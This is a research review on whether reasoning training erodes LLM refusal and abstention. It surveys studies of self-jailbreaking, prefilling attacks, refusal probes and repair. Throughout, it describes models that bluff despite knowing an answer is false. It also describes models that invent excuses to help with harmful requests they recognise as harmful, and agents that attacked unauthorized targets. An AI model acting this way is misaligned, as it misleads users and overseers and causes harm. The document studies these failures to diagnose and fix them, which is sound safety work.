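Models that answer unanswerable questions can often detect that something is wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues saw chains of thought that expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't indicate this in their answers.

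Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in a logic task where the reward encouraged bluffing. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. In models that had learned to bluff, the same classifier still ranked a true claim above a false one 92 to 99% of the time. In that task, training changed what the model reported much more than what it could detect.

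### Does the loss carry over to refusal?

The reward affects abstention directly, because models sometimes write "I don't know" during math training. It can change refusal of harmful requests only through weights that both behaviors use, so the effect on refusal depends on how much the two have in common inside the model.

Researchers study how a model declines to answer by averaging its internal activity on prompts it should decline, then subtracting the average on similar prompts it should answer. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding it to the model's activity usually makes the model decline more often, and subtracting it makes the model decline less often.

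Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found considerable overlap between abstention and refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that called for abstention, one that called for refusal, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the abstention and refusal directions reached 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

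The overlap was stronger in one direction, though. A classifier trained to recognize prompts that called for refusal also recognized those that called for abstention, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on abstention recognized refusal prompts with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This pattern is less worrying than the reverse would be, because the concern here is that losing abstention will weaken refusal.

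Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found less overlap in Qwen3-4B. They separated ambiguous questions from questions about things the model couldn't know. The most effective direction for ambiguous questions had a similarity of only 0.09 to the refusal direction, and subtracting it barely affected refusal. The direction for the second kind of question had a similarity of 0.19, and changing it did affect refusal. Math problems with a deleted fact seem closer to the ambiguous questions, so losing abstention on these problems might do refusal little harm, while guessing at facts the model doesn't know might do more.

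Neither study involved reinforcement learning. They show that manually changing one behavior can change the other, but not that RLVR makes the same kind of change.

The evidence from training is indirect, and most of it suggests that any carry-over is small. In Tülu 3, abstention and the average safety score both fell during RLVR, which is consistent with carry-over. But during DPO, abstention mostly improved while the safety score fell even more than it did during RLVR, so the two don't always move together.

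Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost most of its abstention on UMWP in Song and colleagues' study, while its rate of harmful answers rose only slightly after RLVR on math in Cho and colleagues' study. These were separate runs with different problems and settings, and Cho and colleagues' model learned very little.

Training a model on one puzzle doesn't reliably make it abstain less on another. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model almost stopped abstaining on Countdown after standard training on that puzzle, but it abstained slightly more often on Sudoku. The 14B model abstained less often on both.

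By contrast, the small model refused less often after GRPO on arithmetic. A general habit of answering could explain that loss, but so could other changes to the shared weights. A direct test would be to run the same RLVR with and without unanswerable problems and measure refusal after each. If including those problems preserved refusal as well as abstention, that would be good evidence that the effect carries over from one to the other.

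### Computer-use agents that never learned to stop

A similar question arises for agents that operate a computer, whose task is usually to finish whatever the user asked. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from Qwen3.5-9B in *Beyond Task Completion*. Their main comparison uses supervised training, so it is only an analogy for RLVR. They tested the agent on OS-BLIND, where ordinary-looking instructions lead to harm in a risky setting, and measured how often it avoided completing the harmful task.

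After SFT on successful task recordings alone, the agent avoided 6.70% of the attacks. When the training also included recordings of refusals and of safe ways around hazards, it avoided 66.30%. Almost all of the gain depended on 81 refusals among the 2,740 recordings, since the agent avoided only 13.00% of the attacks without them.

The original model avoided only 5.00% of the attacks, so this is not a case of erosion. Training on completed tasks did not teach the agent when to stop, much as training on solvable problems does not teach a model when to abstain. In both cases, a small share of examples made a large difference. The OS-BLIND score also counts an agent that fails at the task as having avoided the attack, so it does not measure refusal alone.

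Kang and colleagues then ran GRPO on the safety-trained agent, rewarding it only for completing harmless tasks. Its success rate on ordinary computer tasks rose from 49.72% to 54.17%, while its attack avoidance fell only from 66.30% to 64.30%. The agent earned no reward for stopping, yet in this fairly short run it kept nearly all of the caution it had learned from SFT.

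## How do reasoning models argue themselves into complying?

When a user asks for help with something plainly harmful, a reasoning model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that the request is harmful, adds an innocent reason for it, and then helps. Yong and Bach (2025) named this behavior in *Self-Jailbreaking*. The model itself generates the cover story that a user would supply in an ordinary jailbreak.

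Yong and Bach sorted 100 of these chains of thought, from five models, by the kind of excuse they contained. Some assume that the user means well. For example, when asked for a plan to steal card details from a store's customers, s1.1-7B assumed that the request came from a security professional who wanted to test the store's defenses. Others treat the request as hypothetical, as material for a story, or as educational, cite possible benefits of helping, or speculate that the law allows an exception. The most common excuses included assumed good intent, hypothetical situations and possible benefits.

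At least one model, s1.1, didn't copy these excuses from its training data. Its developers trained it on only 1,000 worked solutions to science, math and puzzle problems, and Yong and Bach didn't come across the frequent excuse phrases there, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical." The excuses may come from the habit of considering several readings of a problem, which helps in math, but Yong and Bach didn't test this.

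### How often it happens

The study used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert, detailed help), ignoring the chain of thought. Any score above 1 counted as a successful attack, which is a low bar because a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores 2.

GPT-5 also marked the sentences containing excuses in each chain of thought. Yong and Bach checked its work against 250 chains of thought they had labeled by hand. GPT-5 was right 93.9% of the time when it flagged self-jailbreaking, and it found 93.0% of the cases.

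Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the starting models and 60 to 95% of the time on the reasoning models. Depending on the model, 20 to 60% of the successful attacks had at least one excuse in the chain of thought. The other 40 to 80% had none, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines self-jailbreaking more broadly and reports much higher rates. It counts any case in which the model identifies a risk but still gives an unsafe answer, which covered 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers. In 57% of those cases, the model concluded that adding a warning was enough, and in only 41% did it reinterpret the request as innocent. Innocent reinterpretations therefore appeared in about 38% of R1's unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The agreement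 is only rough because Mao and colleagues took their prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes adversarial prompts.

### Only one of the models had reinforcement learning alone

Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Most learned to reason at least partly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Model | Size | Reasoning training | Does it isolate reinforcement learning? |
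|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three models) | 7B, 14B, 32B | SFT | No |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama | 7B, 8B | SFT | No |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8B | SFT and reinforcement learning | No |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 1.5B | Reinforcement learning after distillation | No |
| UniReason | 14B | Reinforcement learning | Yes, if its starting model refused |
| rStar-Coder | 0.6B | Not stated | Unclear |

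In their main text, Yong and Bach group Nemotron with UniReason as trained only by reinforcement learning, but according to their appendix, NVIDIA built Nemotron on a model distilled from R1. They compared Nemotron with an ordinary Qwen chat model, so the difference between the two includes the effects of distillation.

The remaining model, UniReason, learned from about 47,000 math problems. Its attack success rate is at least 60%, based on the ranges above, and one of the paper's examples of self-jailbreaking comes from it. Yong and Bach list its starting point only as "Qwen3," a family that includes both pretrained and chat models, so it may have had no trained refusals to lose. If it did start from a model that refused, the loss would be far larger than the few points that Cho and colleagues found after RLVR.

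The s1.1 models, which started from Qwen's chat models, offer the cleanest before-and-after comparison, but only for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yong and Bach also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens for every model. In a longer chain of thought, a model might produce more justifications for complying, or it might reject them.

Reinforcement learning can produce self-justifying reasoning in other settings. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learned goals that conflicted with their written principles and then explained away the violations. Rewarding correct math answers creates no such conflict, so that result doesn't show whether RLVR leads to the same kind of reasoning.

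### Models that recognize harm and help anyway

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting, because the models can still identify the requests as harmful. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the reasoning models labeled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

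Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Every request in the labeling test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The 85% figure partly follows from the method, since the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as making excuses for a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. Still, Mao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different judge and different prompts. In every model they tested, failing to notice the harm was the less common cause of unsafe answers.

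A model can recognize harm without refusing because recognition and refusal draw on different internal information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal in Olmo 3 responded to a smaller part of the model's internal information about harm than its harm judgments did. Such a gap would let a model label a request as unsafe and then answer it, with or without an excuse.

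Newer models show a related pattern when they act as agents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes tests in which models sometimes attacked unauthorized targets. Depending on the model, 40% to 99% of the runs with such an attack included reasoning about real-world harm.

### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

Yong and Bach studied what happens inside s1.1-7B, an SFT model, as it generates an excuse. They looked for two directions in its internal activity, one for compliance and one for how harmful the model takes a request to be.

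They took both directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that s1.1-7B started from, because it follows instructions about its own behavior more reliably. For the compliance direction, they gave it 100 questions that touch on safety. One set of instructions told it always to help, and an opposite set told it always to decline. For the perceived-harm direction, the model had to label each question, and the instructions pushed it toward "unsafe" or "safe." They discarded responses that didn't follow the instructions. As with the abstention and refusal directions, the difference in average activity between the two groups of responses gave the direction, $v_\ell$, at each layer $\ell$ of the network. The score for a later sentence measures how far the activity $h_\ell$ at its last token points along that direction:

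$$\mathrm{score}_\ell = \frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here $V$ joins the directions from all layers, which puts every layer on a common scale. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they measure largely separate things.

The paper examines a 26-sentence chain of thought written in response to a request for help setting up a website that promotes hatred. The model starts by breaking down the task. It then writes that such material is illegal in many places, and in the next sentence suggests that the site could be an educational mock-up. Later it suggests that the user might be curious, writing a story or studying extremism. As these excuses appear, the perceived-harm score falls and the compliance score rises. In its final answer, the model describes the request as illegal and unethical, then gives instructions.

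Yong and Bach repeated the measurement on 102 hand-labeled cases. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they kept the preceding text the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacement sentences barely changed the scores (−0.2 and +0.1, respectively). All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harm. Assuming good intent lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculating about the law lowered it the least, by 1.9.

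They then tried to reverse the effect by adding or subtracting these directions while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Without steering, about 90% of the answers that followed an excuse gave a usable outline of the harmful task. Adding the perceived-harm direction right after the excuse increased refusals, and stronger steering increased them further. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals.

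One of these measurements depends heavily on method. Before the chain of thought begins, s1.1-7B appears to represent the requests as safe if the perceived-harm direction comes from response tokens, but as clearly unsafe if it comes from prompt tokens. Perceived harm drops after an excuse with either method.

### Does the excuse cause the compliance?

The excuse might cause the model to comply when it would otherwise have refused. Or the model might already be heading toward compliance and produce an excuse that fits. Yong and Bach favor the first explanation, but their experiments don't establish it.

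The rewriting test shows that an excuse changes the model's internal scores, but it compares them only up to the end of the excuse sentence. The paper doesn't report how often the final answer changed, and the model can write another excuse after one is removed. Steering shows that perceived harm affects refusal, but steering would probably produce refusals whether or not an excuse had lowered perceived harm. Yong and Bach also added s1.1-7B's excuses to harmful prompts and found that they could jailbreak the original Qwen model and others, but those excuses were part of the user's message, where a model has more reason to treat them as true.

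Some of their results favor the second explanation. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was already strongly positive at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning, while Qwen's was strongly negative. When they added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the SFT data, the attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, yet about 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, which no longer led to compliance.

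Reasoning models also often start working out how to do harm without making an excuse just beforehand. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to label 56,931 sentences from 1,018 chains of thought that contained harmful material. In 70% of the chains where the model worked out how to do harm, the five sentences before it began doing so contained neither an excuse nor any mention of safety, though the model may have made an excuse earlier. This pattern was the most common in all four models. Three were trained by SFT on reasoning traces, and the fourth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning.

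*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested the influence of the written reasoning more directly in Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20B. Given one response that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, a simple classifier correctly identified the refusal 84 to 95% of the time, using only the model's internal activity at the first token of the chain of thought. The word at that position predicted the outcome much less accurately.

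The reasoning could still affect whether the model complies, even if the outcome can be predicted early. The first token's activity might make an excuse likely, and the excuse might then cause the model to comply. So Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and had the model finish from the same point several times. After the first 20% of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome, though an excuse in the first 20% could still matter.

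In their most informative test, Ri and colleagues examined points where the text switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, which occurred in 15 to 34% of the chains of thought. For each switch, they generated 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three-quarters happened when the outcome was already nearly certain. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87 to 98% moved the outcome in the direction of the switch.

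This is close to the test missing from *Self-Jailbreaking*, and it suggests that most excuses don't affect the model's decision, although a minority do. But this test covers switches in both directions and doesn't isolate excuses. It also uses models that have already finished training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning changed how much written reasoning influences decisions.

A study of tool use, rather than compliance, shows how a model's reasoning can justify a choice already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they steered that activity to change the decision, the chain of thought often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. The reasoning can't have been the original cause in those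 cases, because the steering changed the decision.

The reasoning text probably has more influence when the decision is close. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that altered reasoning steps had lasting effects on internal safety signals in hard cases, while in easy ones the model soon returned to its earlier course. An excuse may therefore change the model's decision on a borderline request but make little difference when the model was almost certain to answer or refuse. To measure this for self-jailbreaking, researchers could replace each excuse, as Yong and Bach did, and then generate many complete answers from both the original and the altered reasoning. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recommends this kind of repeated sampling over editing the text by hand, because manual edits had small and unstable effects.

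### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that reading a model's chain of thought is often not enough to predict whether its answer will be safe, which suggests that the chain of thought doesn't always settle the outcome. They gave complete chains of thought from s1.1 and DeepSeek's distilled models, all trained by SFT, to people and other language models and asked them to predict whether the final answer would be safe. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity did better than any of them. On StrongREJECT, with s1.1-7B, it scored 69.1 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. In some cases, the chain of thought concluded that the task was illegal, but the model then gave harmful instructions.

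The opposite mismatch may be more common. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often the reasoning and the answer gave conflicting signals about safety. They call this "deceptive safety alignment," but a mismatch counts whether or not the model intended to deceive. They counted reasoning as safe if at least one sentence gave the harm as a reason not to help, or if a safety classifier rated the whole text harmless.

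They also tested prefilling, an attack in which someone other than the model writes the start of its chain of thought to steer it toward compliance. The table shows the percentage of responses with a mismatch.

| Model | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, prefilled | SafeChain, plain | SafeChain, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
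| Gemma 4 8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

Most of the mismatches were unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. In a sample of 100 responses from the distilled Qwen 14B model, the automatic judges found 13 of these and 5 cases of safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. Human reviewers agreed with the judges' classification for 92 of the 100 responses. Self-jailbreaking usually doesn't involve a mismatch, since the reasoning and the answer both end in compliance. But the 13 cases support the view that a model can still answer safely after its chain of thought has headed toward compliance.

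Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues attribute the mismatches to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, but their measurements don't fit this explanation well. The two models with the most mismatches on plain StrongREJECT requests are distilled models trained without reinforcement learning, while gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, had the fewest.

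As further evidence, they show that harmful and harmless prompts look more distinct inside a model when it is about to answer than when it is about to reason. (*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, by contrast, describes a drop in the refusal signal at the end of the reasoning.) But gpt-oss-20B has the same pattern as the distilled models yet has almost no mismatches, so the pattern can't be the whole explanation.

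The same paper tests this more directly by training two of the distilled models with reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless prompts, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. On plain SafeChain requests, mismatches between reasoning and answer fell from 15.0% to 1.2% in the 8B model and from 20.2% to 5.4% in the 14B model. Under prefilling attacks on StrongREJECT, they rose from 33.2% to 35.5% in the 8B model and from 25.6% to 34.5% in the 14B model. When the reward also covered the reasoning, mismatches under prefilling fell to 22.0% and 18.8%. These rewards were for safety, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding correct math answers would do.

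## Is refusal forgotten, suppressed or replaced?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a model starts helping with harmful requests after reasoning training. Forgetting means that training overwrites whatever inside the model produced refusals. Suppression means that the model still generates a signal to refuse, but something blocks it before it affects the answer. Replacement means that training builds a new disposition to comply, which outweighs the old tendency to refuse.

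A simple sketch shows how they differ. Let $r$ be the strength of the refusal signal that a harmful request sets off, $g$ the share of that signal that reaches the answer, and $c$ the strength of the push to comply. The model refuses when

$$g\,r > c$$

Suppose $r = 3$, $g = 1$ and $c = 1$ before reasoning training, so the model refuses. Any one of the three changes in the table would make it comply.

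| Explanation | Change | Refusal signal inside the model | Relearning refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | $r$ falls from 3 to 0.5 | Weak from the start | Slow |
| Suppression | $g$ falls from 1 to 0.2 | Strong at first, weak by the answer | Fast |
| Replacement | $c$ rises from 1 to 4 | Strong throughout, but outweighed | Fast |

The strongest form of forgetting, in which a model can no longer tell that a request is harmful, is unlikely because the reasoning models in *Self-Jailbreaking* still labeled nearly all harmful requests as unsafe. But a model can learn from pretraining text alone that bombs are dangerous and theft is illegal. Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful, and the model could forget this while still recognizing harm.

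### A refusal signal that collapses before the answer

The best-known evidence for suppression comes from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, published in October 2025. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's internal activity at one token, to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered. They trained it on 256 examples, using the last token before the answer, and it classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought and called its output the refusal score.

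In poorly aligned models, the score climbed, leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models from the same family, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the chain of thought. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

They traced the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated each head's contribution by feeding its output alone to the probe. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Before any repair, the attack success rates for two of DeepSeek's distilled models ranged from 19% to 38% on two test sets. Switching off about 3% of the heads, which is about 30 of the 1,024 in an 8B Llama model, brought the rate below 10%.

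The detailed results for the drop come from those same two models, the distilled Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi, which the paper counts as RLVR models, showed little or no drop. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning prevents the drop, because the paper also describes both models as well aligned. The probe was trained to detect upcoming refusals, so a model that goes on to refuse should score high just before its answer.

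A bigger problem with treating the drop as evidence about earlier safety training is that neither distilled model had any. Both started from pretrained checkpoints, so any refusal signal came from pretraining or from the R1 examples they learned to copy. The drop may still help explain why these models comply.

It is also possible that a high probe score means only that the model has recognized harm, not that it intends to refuse. The probe's two sets of training examples differed both in whether the request was harmful and in whether the model refused. A better test compares harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, made this comparison in Qwen3-4B and also compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were clearly different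 throughout. But during the chain of thought, its representations of harmful requests that it would refuse overlapped with those of harmful requests that it would answer. In that model, at least, recognizing harm during the reasoning did not mean planning to refuse.

Switching off the heads doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because refusals would return whether this removed a block on the refusal signal, raising $g$, or a push to comply, lowering $c$.

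### Where in the reasoning the decision falls

A model might be set to refuse until the last few tokens of its reasoning and only then switch to complying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) looked for the point at which the outcome is decided. The study gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, and generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers that followed different chains, so the prompt alone doesn't always determine the outcome.

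To find where the outcome was decided, they took 32 requests for each of two models, choosing cases where the outcome depended on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence in DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, but developed gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20B.

One request asked how to commit identity theft. The distilled Llama's answers averaged 0.98 for compliance when its reasoning opened by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same two openings had similar effects on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B (1.00 and 0.13), perhaps because both models were distilled from R1.

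Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model discover reasoning that works. But gpt-oss-20B is also larger, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules, so the contrast could have other causes. Their paper also shows that not every Qwen3 model should be labeled an "RLVR model", because Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, without reinforcement learning.

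Both studies include the distilled Llama 8B. Its refusal score stays high until the end of the reasoning, yet on requests it might either refuse or answer, its first sentence often determines which it does. Both results make sense if the score mostly reflects whether the model recognizes harm. Ri and colleagues also found, in other models, that internal activity at the start of the reasoning predicts the outcome, which suggests an early decision.

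### Refusals that depend on the opening words

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed that refusal training is shallow. In their account, which Yamaguchi and colleagues summarize, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the user's prompt, so if it has learned to write "I'm sorry" there, the rest of the refusal follows easily.

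Training data may encourage this narrow habit, because so many refusals begin in the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures the repetition with stable rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the training examples push the model. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$, the stable rank of the first-token targets is

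$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if the refusals are spread evenly over four openings. In fine-tuning experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, more varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove by deleting a single internal direction.

In another test of the idea, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled the attention heads that mattered most for reasoning, then measured both reasoning and safety. It took the results as support for the view that current refusals depend more on shallow habits than on reasoning about harm.

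A long chain of thought could bypass such a habit. The model learned to apologize at the start of its response, but a reasoning model starts by restating the task and working on it. Hundreds of tokens of problem solving then separate the request from the answer, unlike in ordinary refusal examples. Reasoning training could therefore suppress the old habit, leaving it intact but ineffective. If so, the model should refuse more often when it has to answer directly, as the distilled models did when researchers cut their reasoning short.

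*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse, that reasoning can hide the damage done by harmful fine-tuning. When 75% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the model behaved much better if it reasoned before answering, and about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the damage. When 90% or more were harmful, the damage showed even after full reasoning. One proposed explanation is that the fine-tuning used answers without reasoning, so it mainly changed how the model answered directly.

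The two cases are consistent if training mostly changes the kind of response it trains on. Fine-tuning on direct answers would then have little effect on how the model behaves after reasoning, and training on long solutions would leave its direct refusals largely intact. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning with reasoning included would test this, by showing whether the damage was still hidden when the model reasoned.

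### Evidence of damage

The strongest case for forgetting is that reasoning and refusal use some of the same parts of a model. Yan and colleagues used SFT to train eight models on GSM8K math solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by 4.96 points on average. They also tested a version of the data that only required the model to copy information from the problems. Training on this version lowered the rate by 0.05 points, while training on the reasoning version raised it by 5.27. The damage therefore came from learning to reason about the problems, not from seeing their wording.

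They then looked for neurons that were more active when a model refused a request than when it complied with a slightly different version. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.26 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Switching off the refusal-related neurons also reduced math accuracy by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. Some of the neurons that support refusal evidently also support math.

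To see whether math takes over these neurons, the team combined two quantities: the average fall in activity on harmful requests, $a$, and the average rise in activity on math problems, $b$. Their measure is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

which is high only when both changes are large. Across eight checkpoints from Qwen3-4B's training, it had a correlation of 0.89 with the increase in harmful answers. The average across four models was 0.65, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence, although KL divergence did better in OLMo-2-1B. Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, and any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated.

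Shared neurons make overwriting possible, but they don't show that it happened. The team also found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that help it refuse, and these heads kept their characteristic attention pattern after the math training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts and distorts the representations behind refusal, which suggests damage, but it doesn't study reinforcement learning.

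Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested recognition of harmful requests separately from refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 distilled reasoning examples. After training, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. A probe for harmful requests still scored 0.98. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse or comply, became no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

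Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it. This would fit the loss of the link between recognition and refusal, but the conclusion is too strong, because both models still failed to fulfill about three-quarters or more of the requests. The second probe also had few examples of fulfilled requests to train on for the original models, which fulfilled only 30 to 40 of the 300. And if fine-tuning moved the decision into the chain of thought, a probe applied earlier could miss it.

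The same study measured how far training moved the models along a direction that runs from compliance to refusal. The 7B model moved toward compliance in all five layers examined. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward compliance and others toward refusal, so the average was close to zero even though the model's harmful answers had doubled. This measurement also can't distinguish forgetting from replacement, because a weaker refusal signal and a stronger push to comply both move the model toward compliance. The compliance direction in *Self-Jailbreaking* has the same limitation.

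The damage isn't universal. The study looked for safety falling while reasoning held steady or improved, and Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3B and two training runs with a 14B Qwen model didn't show this pattern.

Parts of a model's refusal mechanism can survive fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction from the original Llama-2 chat model and built it into the weights of a version fine-tuned on medical data, which cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's later layers could therefore still turn the original signal into a refusal. But a strong enough refusal signal could also overcome suppression or replacement, so this result doesn't show whether refusal had been forgotten, suppressed or replaced.

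### How quickly refusals return

Three studies report large effects from very little safety data. If a few examples bring refusals back, most of what refusal depends on has probably survived reasoning training, because a model that had lost it would have to learn to refuse almost from scratch.

| Study | Model | Safety data | Unsafe answers before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | 50 examples | 80.2 | 4.9 |
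| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Distilled Qwen 7B | 700 examples | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Distilled Llama 8B | 700 examples | 32.0 | 5.0 |
| Latif and colleagues | VibeThinker-3B | 30 prompts | 15.4 | 9.9 |

The rates come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

For s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach mixed the 50 safety examples into a fresh run of the reasoning training, so the examples prevented the loss of refusals rather than reversing it. The examples also made the new model less compliant by the study's internal measure, but it still made excuses for helping, which fits replacement somewhat better.

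Researchers repaired the distilled models with 700 examples, 1.7% of a 40,000-example safety dataset, chosen for the largest drops in refusal score. Training on all 40,000 lowered the rates only a little further, to 1.0% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. But these models had no safety training before distillation. They may have improved quickly only because refusal is easy to teach to a model that already recognizes harm. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the same 700 examples to a similar model that had never learned to refuse.

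VibeThinker-3B is the only one of the four whose training wasn't purely SFT. Latif and colleagues repaired it using 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores their responses, and moves the weights toward the copies that do best. With a penalty for moving away from VibeThinker's original weights, the unsafe rate fell to slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. It fell only to 13.8% without the penalty. A fairly small change to the weights was apparently enough to repair the model, which counts against deep forgetting.

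This recovery was slower than it may sound, because training used 90,000 responses to the 30 prompts. GRPO with 1,000 prompts and 19,200 responses barely changed the unsafe rate (15.2%). Each method had only one training run, and the same Claude model judged the responses in training and in the final test.

Fast recovery makes deep forgetting less likely, but it doesn't show whether refusal was suppressed or replaced. A few examples might restore a suppressed refusal signal or weaken a new tendency to comply, and either change could be small. Refusal can also disappear quickly, as it did after training on ten harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study.

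The refusals that return may also be narrow. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-tuned versions of the distilled Qwen 7B. Both responded safely to every harmful request that was stated directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful goal from scattered information. A new habit of refusing obvious requests would produce this pattern even if no deeper safety behavior had returned.

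### An experiment on reinforcement learning alone

Most of this evidence comes from SFT, but Labunets followed the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B through SFT, DPO and RLVR and found that it stayed closely aligned across these stages. RLVR can therefore leave a model's representation of refusal mostly unchanged. However, the model still refused nearly everything after each stage, so the result can't explain what happens when RLVR does erode refusal.

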